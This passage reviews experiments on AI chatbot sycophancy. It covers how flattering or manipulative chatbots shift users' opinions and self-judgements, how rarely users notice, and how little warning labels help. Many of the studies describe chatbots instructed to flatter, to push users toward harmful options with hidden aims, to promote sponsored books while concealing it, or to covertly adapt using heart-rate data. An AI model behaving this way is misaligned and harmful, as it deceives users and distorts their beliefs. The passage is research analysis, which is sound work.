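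In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, flattering chatbots made political opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. Disagreeable chatbots made opinions less extreme by 2.28 points relative to the control group. The unprompted version of GPT-4o did not significantly change how extreme opinions were, although the researchers had predicted it would. In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) quotes these figures from the preprint.

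Accounts of the study differ on whether disagreeable chatbots also made people less certain. Hedrih says they reduced both extremity and certainty, while Iyer mentions a change in certainty only for flattering chatbots. The abstract of the preprint's first version supports Hedrih, but leaves unclear whether certainty fell relative to the control group or only relative to participants' earlier answers.

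Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no overall difference in how often chatbots that flattered and those that didn't changed people's opinions. They recruited 200 people to discuss three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, while the default had no special instructions. Participants changed their opinion rating in 36.1% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, 37.7% with the default, 35.7% with the mild flatterer and 38.9% with the strong one.

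With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Confidence also rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 3.6% with the default. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the overall test across the four versions fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests.

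### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Naveed and Fain's main comparison counts any change of opinion, whether the participant became more or less extreme. A flattering chatbot and a critical one could therefore change opinions equally often but in opposite directions, and there are signs of this in their results. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19.0% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version and in 26.4% to 28.3% of discussions with the others. The researchers did not report a test of this difference, but its direction is what one would expect from the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

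The comparison group matters at least as much. If both extremity figures that Iyer quotes are relative to the control group, the flattering and disagreeable chatbots left people about 5 points apart, and flattery accounted for only a little over half of that gap. An experiment with only those two chatbots would have produced the same gap but could not have shown how much of it was due to flattery. The live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues has this limitation. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one.

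| Experiment | Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with | Result for the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of political opinions | Conversation about pets | Higher |
| Cheng and colleagues | Self-perceived rightness | Disapproving chatbot | Higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Self-rating against the average person | Neutral chatbot | No clear difference |
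| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between choices of people with opposite leanings | No chatbot | Smaller with the ordinary chatbot, no clear difference with the more sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain | How often opinions changed | Accuracy-focused chatbot | No clear difference |

The task probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann gave people unfamiliar but fully described problems, so a chatbot could point out something a participant had overlooked. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot usually knows only what the user has told it, so it can suggest how the friend might feel but can't report what the friend would say. A flattering reply therefore contains less new information to counteract the flattery. The moral decisions in the experiment do not settle this, because deciding how much to share with a stranger is different from judging something one has already done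 and may feel guilty about.

Two of the studies suggest that selective arguments do more than compliments to make people's positions more extreme. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues told some of the flattering and disagreeable chatbots to provide facts and told others not to. Flattering chatbots led to more extreme opinions than disagreeable ones only when both provided facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments supporting a participant's leaning predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and that flattering language predicted it least well.

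A user who discounts an AI's compliments may still accept the one-sided facts it presents. People's belief that they were in the right might work differently, because approval can itself seem like evidence that they behaved decently. No experiment so far has separated the effect of approval from that of one-sided facts on how people judge their own conduct.

### Instructed flattery and ordinary chatbots

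None of these experiments used a chatbot trained to maximise engagement, so their relevance to real products depends partly on how closely ordinary chatbots resemble the ones instructed to flatter.

Ordinary chatbots often approve of users on personal matters. Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is a difference in percentage points, though it is easily misread as a ratio. On general requests for advice, the human baseline was 39% and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher, so they affirmed users in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position. They also affirmed the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% of replies about potentially harmful actions, such as lying to an employer.

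The flattering chatbot in the live-chat study affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, according to Cheng and colleagues. The disapproving chatbot was less realistic, so the study gives a better idea of how people feel after using an ordinary chatbot than of how much that chatbot has changed them.

Naveed and Fain compared a default chatbot with one version instructed to focus on accuracy and two instructed to flatter. On a set of questions about personal and social situations, the default chatbot validated the user in 78% of replies, compared with 50% for the accuracy-focused version and 94% for both flattering versions. Participants rated the default no differently from the flattering versions on respect, satisfaction and trust, but rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Users apparently perceived the default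 chatbot much as they did the flattering versions.

When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answers to factual questions, the default version finished with 59.6% correct, the mildly flattering version with 44.7% and the strongly flattering version with 8.7%. A chatbot instructed to flatter can therefore sound like an ordinary one but be more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged.

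Whether ordinary chatbots and those instructed to be sycophantic affect people similarly seems to depend on the task. In the rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people with an unmodified chatbot did about as badly as those with one instructed to confirm their guesses. But in the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, unprompted GPT-4o did not make political opinions significantly more extreme, while the flattering version did. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that their two versions had different effects. To check which version was more typical, they sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model supported users' leanings about as much as their ordinary chatbot did, and much less than the version instructed to be more sycophantic. The messages were mostly about impersonal decisions, so this does not show that ordinary chatbots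 are equally restrained about users' quarrels.

Optimising for engagement may not make products as flattering as possible. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People seem to prefer approval to neutrality or criticism, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to that point.

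Finally, a chatbot can inflate people's self-assessment without flattering them. Someone who solves problems with a chatbot's help may count its work as their own and overestimate how well they did. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions alone.

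## Experiments on whether people notice

Rathje and colleagues asked people how biased a chatbot was, and Cheng and colleagues asked how objective it was, but these ratings only indirectly measure whether people noticed. Other researchers have asked people to compare two chatbots, to say whether a chatbot's opinions had shifted towards theirs, or to pick out the products it was promoting. Nearly all of these systems were instructed or hard-coded to agree with users, steer them or sell to them, and none had learned to do so from users' approval.

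### Two chatbots compared

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tests most directly whether people notice, though it is one of the smallest experiments. In it, 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning repaired two faulty programs, each of which trained a simple prediction model and contained four planted errors. They repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on the student's misconceptions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to go along with these misconceptions, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected them. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

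On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which could easily be no improvement at all. They also over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot for about 47% of their time with it, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Over-relying meant acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed a mistaken idea.

At the end, an interviewer asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 (29%) mentioned something related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot had just validated their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve said they had noticed none. The paper's main figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines the last two groups. Its introduction overstates this by saying that 71% detected no differences at all.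 Classifying the answers also took judgement. The researchers counted one student as having noticed only a difference in tone, though the student also said that the less sycophantic chatbot focused more on truth.

With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% runs from about 51% to 85%. The study is good evidence that novices often miss even strong sycophancy in a short task, but it doesn't show how often chatbot users in general miss it. No group used two identical chatbots, so it's unclear how many students would have called one more agreeable anyway. Seeing two chatbots in one session probably made the sycophancy easier to notice than in ordinary use, but each chatbot came with a different program, which gave students another explanation for any difference.

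The students gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher scores for suggesting alternative ideas, for how much the model had improved, and for how engaged they had felt. The other five ratings, including helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. Some students therefore seem to have realised that one session had gone worse without realising that the chatbot was responsible.

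Several students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's failures. One thought the session had gone badly because they had asked poor questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Unnoticed sycophancy can therefore lower people's opinion of themselves as well as raise it.

Knowing about sycophancy did not seem to help much. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, twelve students described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Eight of them had missed the sycophancy in the experiment. One of the eight said that a chatbot's agreement makes them take its answers "with a grain of salt", but this was the same student who blamed their own questions.

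*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who check for sycophancy by giving the chatbot flawed arguments or comparing its answers with those of another company's chatbot. These users were already suspicious, so their accounts show that people can detect sycophancy but not how many do.

Noticing the sycophancy did not reliably protect students from it. Two of the seven who noticed had over-relied on the chatbot, though they may have noticed only in hindsight. Sycophancy reduced the accuracy of students' beliefs much less if they used chatbots heavily, but heavy users were no more likely to notice it. This is weak evidence because only seven students noticed, but it is consistent with people being able to resist an influence without noticing it.

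### Agreement as a sign of good arguments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied agreement with opinions, which is harder to call wrong than the agreement with technical mistakes that Bo and her co-authors studied. They randomly assigned 224 Americans to discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions began with a balanced view and gradually adopted the participant's, while the other two stayed balanced. In each pair, one version was warm and enthusiastic and the other was neutral in tone.

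Afterwards, participants rated three statements about whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs. The average rating was 4.6 out of 7 for the sycophantic versions and 4.0 for the balanced ones. Sun and Wang needed this difference only to confirm that their instructions had worked, and it is small as a measure of whether people notice. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had used a sycophantic version would give the higher rating a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The statements also described the behaviour outright, which should have made it easier to recognise.

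Participants' written comments suggest one reason. A 26-year-old man saw that the chatbot was agreeing with him but did not think it was programmed to; he thought he was "making good points". Another man thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its view if the user's arguments were valid. Both had noticed the agreement but attributed it to the quality of their reasoning. The woman who cancelled on her friend might likewise readily say that the chatbot took her side because she was right.

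Other participants were more suspicious, and one called the chatbot a disingenuous "yes man". This reaction was common among those who used the version that was both sycophantic and warm. On a seven-point scale of authenticity, which included whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please, the warm chatbot scored 3.6 when sycophantic and 4.0 when balanced. The one with a neutral tone seemed more authentic when sycophantic, scoring 4.1 compared with 3.7 when balanced.

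This matters because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people just as much in a neutral style as in a warm one. If both results hold, users who watch for gushing will miss neutral flattery that influences them just as much. However, the reversal only just reached statistical significance, and authenticity is an indirect measure of noticing.

Participants also showed less resistance to the sycophantic versions, on a measure that combined irritation with how much they looked for flaws in the replies. Users who are not looking for flaws are less likely to notice that the chatbot's agreement is unearned.

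The study provides little evidence on whether people recognise influence. Sycophancy did not significantly change attitudes to self-driving cars on average, but the main test was poorly suited to finding a change because the shifts would cancel out if agreement made supporters more favourable and opponents less so. However, most individual ratings stayed within a point of where they began, so any effect was probably small.

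### Hidden motives in financial and emotional advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how many people mentioned ulterior motives in their feedback. They didn't ask about such motives, to avoid making people suspicious.

The 233 participants worked through three hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options in the emotional scenarios were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot, a manipulative one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or a manipulative one with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

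| Chatbot | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, financial | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

In the financial scenarios, people were clearly more suspicious of the manipulative chatbots than of the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the percentages represent only one, three and four people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Across both manipulative chatbots, about 21% of people mentioned a motive in the financial scenarios and 9% in the emotional ones. With groups of fewer than 80 people, that gap is only just larger than chance would readily produce.

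People mentioned the manipulation less often in the emotional scenarios than in the financial ones, even though it increased switches to a harmful option by around 30 percentage points in both. In the emotional scenarios, people switched in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figures were about 60% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral chatbot.

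Part of the explanation may be that shoppers can check advice against prices or reviews, while someone deciding whether to blame herself for a quarrel has nothing similar to check. The tactics also differed. In the financial scenarios, the chatbot with the list of tactics more often used urgency and made-up information. In the emotional ones, it relied more on making users feel good. It sometimes reassured them and reinforced what they already thought, which is close to social sycophancy and doesn't look like a sales pitch.

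Self-assessment is more like the emotional scenarios than the financial ones. If people really are worse at noticing influence in the emotional scenarios, experiments on shopping probably overstate how well they would notice a chatbot changing their view of themselves.

All these percentages are minimums, because some people may have had suspicions they did not write down. Sabour and colleagues also treat helpfulness ratings as evidence that people were unaware. Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. This evidence is much weaker than the comments, because someone can find a chatbot helpful and still suspect its motives.

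### Sponsored products and a known right answer

Experiments with advertising let researchers check whether people can correctly identify which products are being promoted. The shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which some books were secretly sponsored, involved 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Those in the chatbot groups used one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The identification score in the table is the proportion of the books a person named that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero.

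| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

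Of the people who used the chatbot instructed to persuade, 22.3% reported bias. The best comparison is with users of the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. The published figures imply that about 10% of them reported bias, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. For the chatbot that hid its aim, d′ is about 0.25. People therefore detected the persuasion only weakly, even though it more than doubled how often they chose a sponsored book.

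The score of 35.1% with warnings and labels is surprisingly low, since participants could have named the labelled books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was arguing. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. If so, the score understates how many noticed the promotion. Choices differed by 5.7 percentage points between the labelled and unlabelled versions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

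The chatbots' tactics also help explain why so few people noticed. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the best predictors of whether people chose a sponsored one. The researchers did not vary these tactics independently, so this is only a correlation. Still, readers can see an overexcited description on the screen, but they have to know something about a book to see that it deserved a better description. Flattery can also work by omission, as when a chatbot never mentions the friend's side of a quarrel and so gives the woman nothing to object to.

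Before the debrief, 30% to 39% of people across the study chose to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After it, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. They may just have liked it, but the result also suggests that learning about an influence does not necessarily undo it.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied a less conspicuous kind of promotion, in which a chatbot worked product recommendations into its answers to ordinary requests. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements or with advertisements marked by a small "sponsored" icon. They wrote a median of 20 messages. In the versions with advertisements, the chatbot advertised in every reply where a product was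 even remotely relevant.

The paper says that about half of participants noticed no advertisements even when the chatbot disclosed them. More precisely, 29 of the 58 people in the groups with the icon did not notice it. Most people in the advertising groups, between 67% and 88% depending on the version, noticed products or brands but didn't always recognise them as advertising. One participant had seen the names of two online course providers and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertising links were references.

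Like the man who thought he was making good points, these participants saw what the chatbot was doing but mistakenly gave it an innocent explanation. This suggests that asking people a question such as "Did the chatbot agree with you?" would greatly overstate how many understand that they are being flattered.

Participants mostly began to describe the advertisements negatively once the survey asked about products. Asking the chatbot was not a reliable way to detect advertising, since one participant reported that it had denied being paid to advertise. The comparison is incomplete without the number of people in the advertisement-free groups who thought they had seen advertising.

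### Suggestions that become the user's own words

Unlike an advertisement, an AI's suggested ending to a sentence becomes part of what the writer says if the writer accepts it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant changed the opinions participants expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and also shifted participants' answers in a survey afterwards.

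The follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), dealt more directly with awareness. In two experiments, a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware both that it was biased and that it had influenced them.

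This is one of the few studies to separate noticing an assistant's bias from recognising its influence on oneself, and most people did neither. Anyone who called the assistant balanced was mistaken, but it may not have influenced some of the people who denied its influence.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why writers find this influence hard to notice. People accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so each decision felt like their own. But an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, and they could not weigh the ones it left out. They also rewrote its suggestions in their own tone and tied them to their own experience, so little of the text still looked like the AI's. The study did not isolate cause and effect, but its explanation fits the experiments well.

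The same could happen when a woman asks a chatbot to help her describe a quarrel. If it suggests "I needed to protect my energy" and she accepts this because it seems true, then builds on it, she may later remember the thought as hers. The chatbot would still have influenced what she came to believe, even though she agreed with it.

### How far people think an AI has moved them

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested most directly whether people notice an AI's influence on them, although their experiment did not involve flattery or chatbots. 120 people watched dots move across a screen for a second, estimated what percentage were moving to the right, and then saw an algorithm's estimate. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 rounds each. One was always accurate, one overestimated by about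 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of a similar size in both directions.

Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so any change in their estimates came from what they had learned in earlier rounds. The biased algorithm raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. On a common scale, the two algorithms influenced people equally.

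When participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, they rated the accurate one clearly higher than the biased one. They rated the biased algorithm's influence no differently from that of the algorithm with random errors, although only the biased algorithm had skewed their estimates in one direction. Participants seem to have been more willing to acknowledge influence that helped them than influence that misled them, which resembles the bias blind spot.

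Glickman and Sharot say that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect. This somewhat overstates the result, because the ratings show that people underestimated its influence relative to the accurate algorithm's, not that they thought it had none. Two points out of 100 is also a small shift to notice in oneself. And the comparison is valid only if becoming more biased and becoming more accurate can be measured on one scale. Participants may have rated something else, such as how much they had trusted each algorithm.

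The result nevertheless suggests a problem with asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them. If people judge influence partly by whether the source was right, those who think the chatbot gave them good advice may report more influence than those it misled. Flattery complicates this, because the people it misleads tend to think the advice was good.

In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their estimates became more biased over the rounds. This gradual change may be especially hard to notice because each round shifts a person's estimates only slightly.

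### Adaptation that never appears in the conversation

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of influence that, unlike a flattering reply, has a source that does not appear in the text. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and each held four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt to it without mentioning the data. The researchers told participants about the use of this data only after the second conversation.

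Before people knew about the data, they rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it had the data (3.8 out of 7) than when it didn't (2.3). Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the data and 12 of 46 without it. The data may not have helped the chatbot identify people's emotions accurately. With the data and the accompanying instructions, it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which may be why people found it more persuasive.

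The researchers asked participants in interviews whether they thought the chatbot was using non-verbal information, but do not report how many noticed. Their most useful evidence on awareness comes from after the disclosure. One participant said they knew the chatbot was using their body's signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Persuasiveness ratings fell after the disclosure, but there was no clear difference in how much opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the fall in ratings may have had another cause, such as tiredness.

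People can know that a chatbot adapts to them without seeing how it has adapted a particular reply. The same is true when a chatbot is given a profile of the user, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found can increase inappropriate agreement. A user may know that her chatbot remembers things about her, but to see how this changed a reply, she would need to compare it with the one a stranger would have received.

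### Noticing and recognising influence

Most of these experiments test whether people noticed something about the system. Far fewer test whether people recognised a change in themselves.

| Experiment | Noticing | Recognising influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Differences between two chatbots | One rating of the chatbot's effect on confidence |
| Sun and Wang | Whether the chatbot adopted the user's opinions | Not tested |
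| Sabour and colleagues | Unprompted mentions of a motive | Not tested |
| Salvi and colleagues | Bias, and which books it favoured | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Brands, advertisements and the "sponsored" icon | Comments on whether the chatbot changed their minds |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant's bias | Influence on attitudes to social issues |
| Glickman and Sharot | Not tested | Influence on estimates of moving dots |
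| Wei and colleagues | Interview question, with no rate reported | Interview question on whether they felt persuaded |

Only two studies, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues and by Glickman and Sharot, measured an influence and compared it with people's beliefs about it. Neither concerned how people see themselves. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured self-assessment, but their ratings of bias and objectivity were about the chatbot. None of these experiments both showed that an AI had changed how people rated their own traits or conduct and tested whether people knew about the change.

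The nearest attempt is a single question in the study of novice programmers. After using each of two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, students rated how much it had increased their confidence in their ideas. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Students also rated their confidence in twelve statements about the program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot reduced their confidence in their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one left it roughly unchanged.

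The students who used the sycophantic chatbot may therefore have been right that it had not made them more confident. The harm was that they kept mistaken beliefs that the other chatbot would have weakened. Something similar could happen to a man who is sure he behaved well in a quarrel. If a chatbot agrees with him, his opinion of himself may not change, so he could remember his earlier view perfectly and still not notice that a less flattering chatbot might have led him to question it.

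## Whether warnings, labels and training protect users

If most people don't notice when a chatbot is flattering or steering them, one remedy is to tell them. Researchers have tried banners, written warnings, live alerts and lessons in how chatbots work. Some of these measures made chatbots much less persuasive when arguing for something the user did not already believe, but there is much less evidence that they protect people from flattery.

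### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on a chatbot like the one in the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues. It ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. The 2,610 participants had all experienced a conflict similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone. They discussed a real conflict with the chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the screen:

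- no banner
- a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being

The banner stayed above the chat throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and their own conduct. The table shows how far ratings differed, in standard deviations, from those of the group with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the ratings of conduct.

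| Rating | AI banner | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity of the replies | No clear difference | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear difference | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear difference | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Self-perceived rightness | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
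| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings therefore helped people notice the chatbot's influence a little, as measured by how objective they thought it was, but there is no clear evidence that they helped people resist it.

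That is weaker than showing that the warnings had no effect on resistance. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if its confidence interval excluded an improvement that large, meaning a fall in self-perceived rightness or a rise in willingness to repair. For willingness to repair, the AI banner and the warning with harms meet this standard, but the plain flattery warning does not, because its interval extends to 0.17. For self-perceived rightness, neither warning meets it, because their intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The AI banner's interval ends at 0.15 after rounding, so the rounded figure doesn't show whether the banner meets the standard.

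The paper's title also overstates the contrast between two of its results. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and self-perceived rightness by 0.08 or 0.09. These drops are almost the same size, but only the first was statistically significant.

The experiment makes a large protective effect unlikely. Assuming ratings of rightness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, even an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would be only 0.3 points. In the earlier live-chat study, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who used the disapproving one. But everyone in the warning experiment used the flattering chatbot, so it's unclear how much flattery had changed their ratings. If flattery has only a small effect compared with a neutral chatbot, a reduction of 0.3 points could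 be a large share of that effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots can cause in political discussions. However, overconfidence in a political opinion differs from overconfidence about one's own conduct.

### Why a warning might not help

Perhaps flattery works by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, and a factual warning does not change that feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither warning detectably reduced it. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because they did not vary how understood people felt. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues also gives some evidence against the explanation, because people felt better understood by the flattering chatbot than by the neutral one but did not become more certain of their perspectives. Feeling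 understood may better explain why people like a flattering chatbot than why they think they were right.

People may also believe the warning but think it doesn't apply to them, as the third-person effect suggests. The woman who cancelled on her friend may read in the banner that the chatbot could agree with her even when she is wrong, but she thinks she is right, so she sees no reason to discount its agreement. One of Sun and Wang's participants reasoned similarly when he attributed a chatbot's agreement to his own good points. In the warning-label experiment, participants rated the objectivity of the replies in their own conversations. Ratings fell, so some people must have applied the warning to themselves, but the fall was small enough that many may not have.

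Another explanation is that flattery works even on people who know it is insincere. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere flattery actually works*, studied compliments from marketers with an obvious ulterior motive. People discounted the compliments in their considered opinion of the flatterer, but their initial favourable reaction persisted and had more influence than the considered opinion. This could explain why someone keeps using a chatbot she distrusts. It fits the warning-label experiment less well, because the warnings there lowered people's opinion of the flatterer and their wish to return, but did not clearly change their opinion of themselves.

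A simpler explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot but no better basis for judging themselves. No experiment has tested this directly. The woman may decide to ignore the chatbot's approval and still know nothing more about how her friend felt. The same is true of the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model, who avoids delusion but doesn't learn the truth. The woman may also remember the chatbot's arguments, which can seem just as convincing after she stops trusting their source.

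### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that try to change people's minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. They instructed GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 to shift each participant's view on a political topic. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively.

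The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand do not report whether warned participants were better at noticing the persuasion, so the result is evidence only that the warning helped them resist it.

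*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label for AI-generated content before and during the chat. A third saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would promote and the order to hide its aim.

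Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions. Seeing the instructions also made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and made them argue back more in their own minds. These effects may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and the experiment does not show which part of the card mattered.

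Warnings seem to work better against persuasion than against flattery partly because researchers express the effects differently. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings halved persuasion, a pooled reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the British experiment, a reduction of 6.8 points was 0.25 standard deviations. If attitudes varied as widely among Orchinik and Rand's American participants, 2 points would be about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the non-significant effect of the plain flattery warning on self-perceived rightness. Orchinik and Rand could express their reduction as a proportion because they had measured attitudes before the conversation and knew how far unwarned people moved. The warning-label experiment did not provide that comparison.

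The tasks also differed in a way that probably matters. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against participants' opinions, or in a randomly chosen direction if participants were near the middle of the scale. A warned participant could resist by keeping her opinion. To resist a flattering chatbot, a person may have to give up a comfortable opinion of herself, and distrust alone gives her no reason to do so.

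The British results partly test this explanation, because that chatbot promoted the same policy whatever the participant already thought. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on participants' prior support for the policy, but their planned tests concerned anger and counterarguing, so the results do not show whether warnings protect people from arguments they already agree with.

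These results also bear on laws that rely on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI system. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, relies partly on the same kind of disclosure. In the British experiment, 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The plain AI banner on the flattering chatbot also had no detectable effect.

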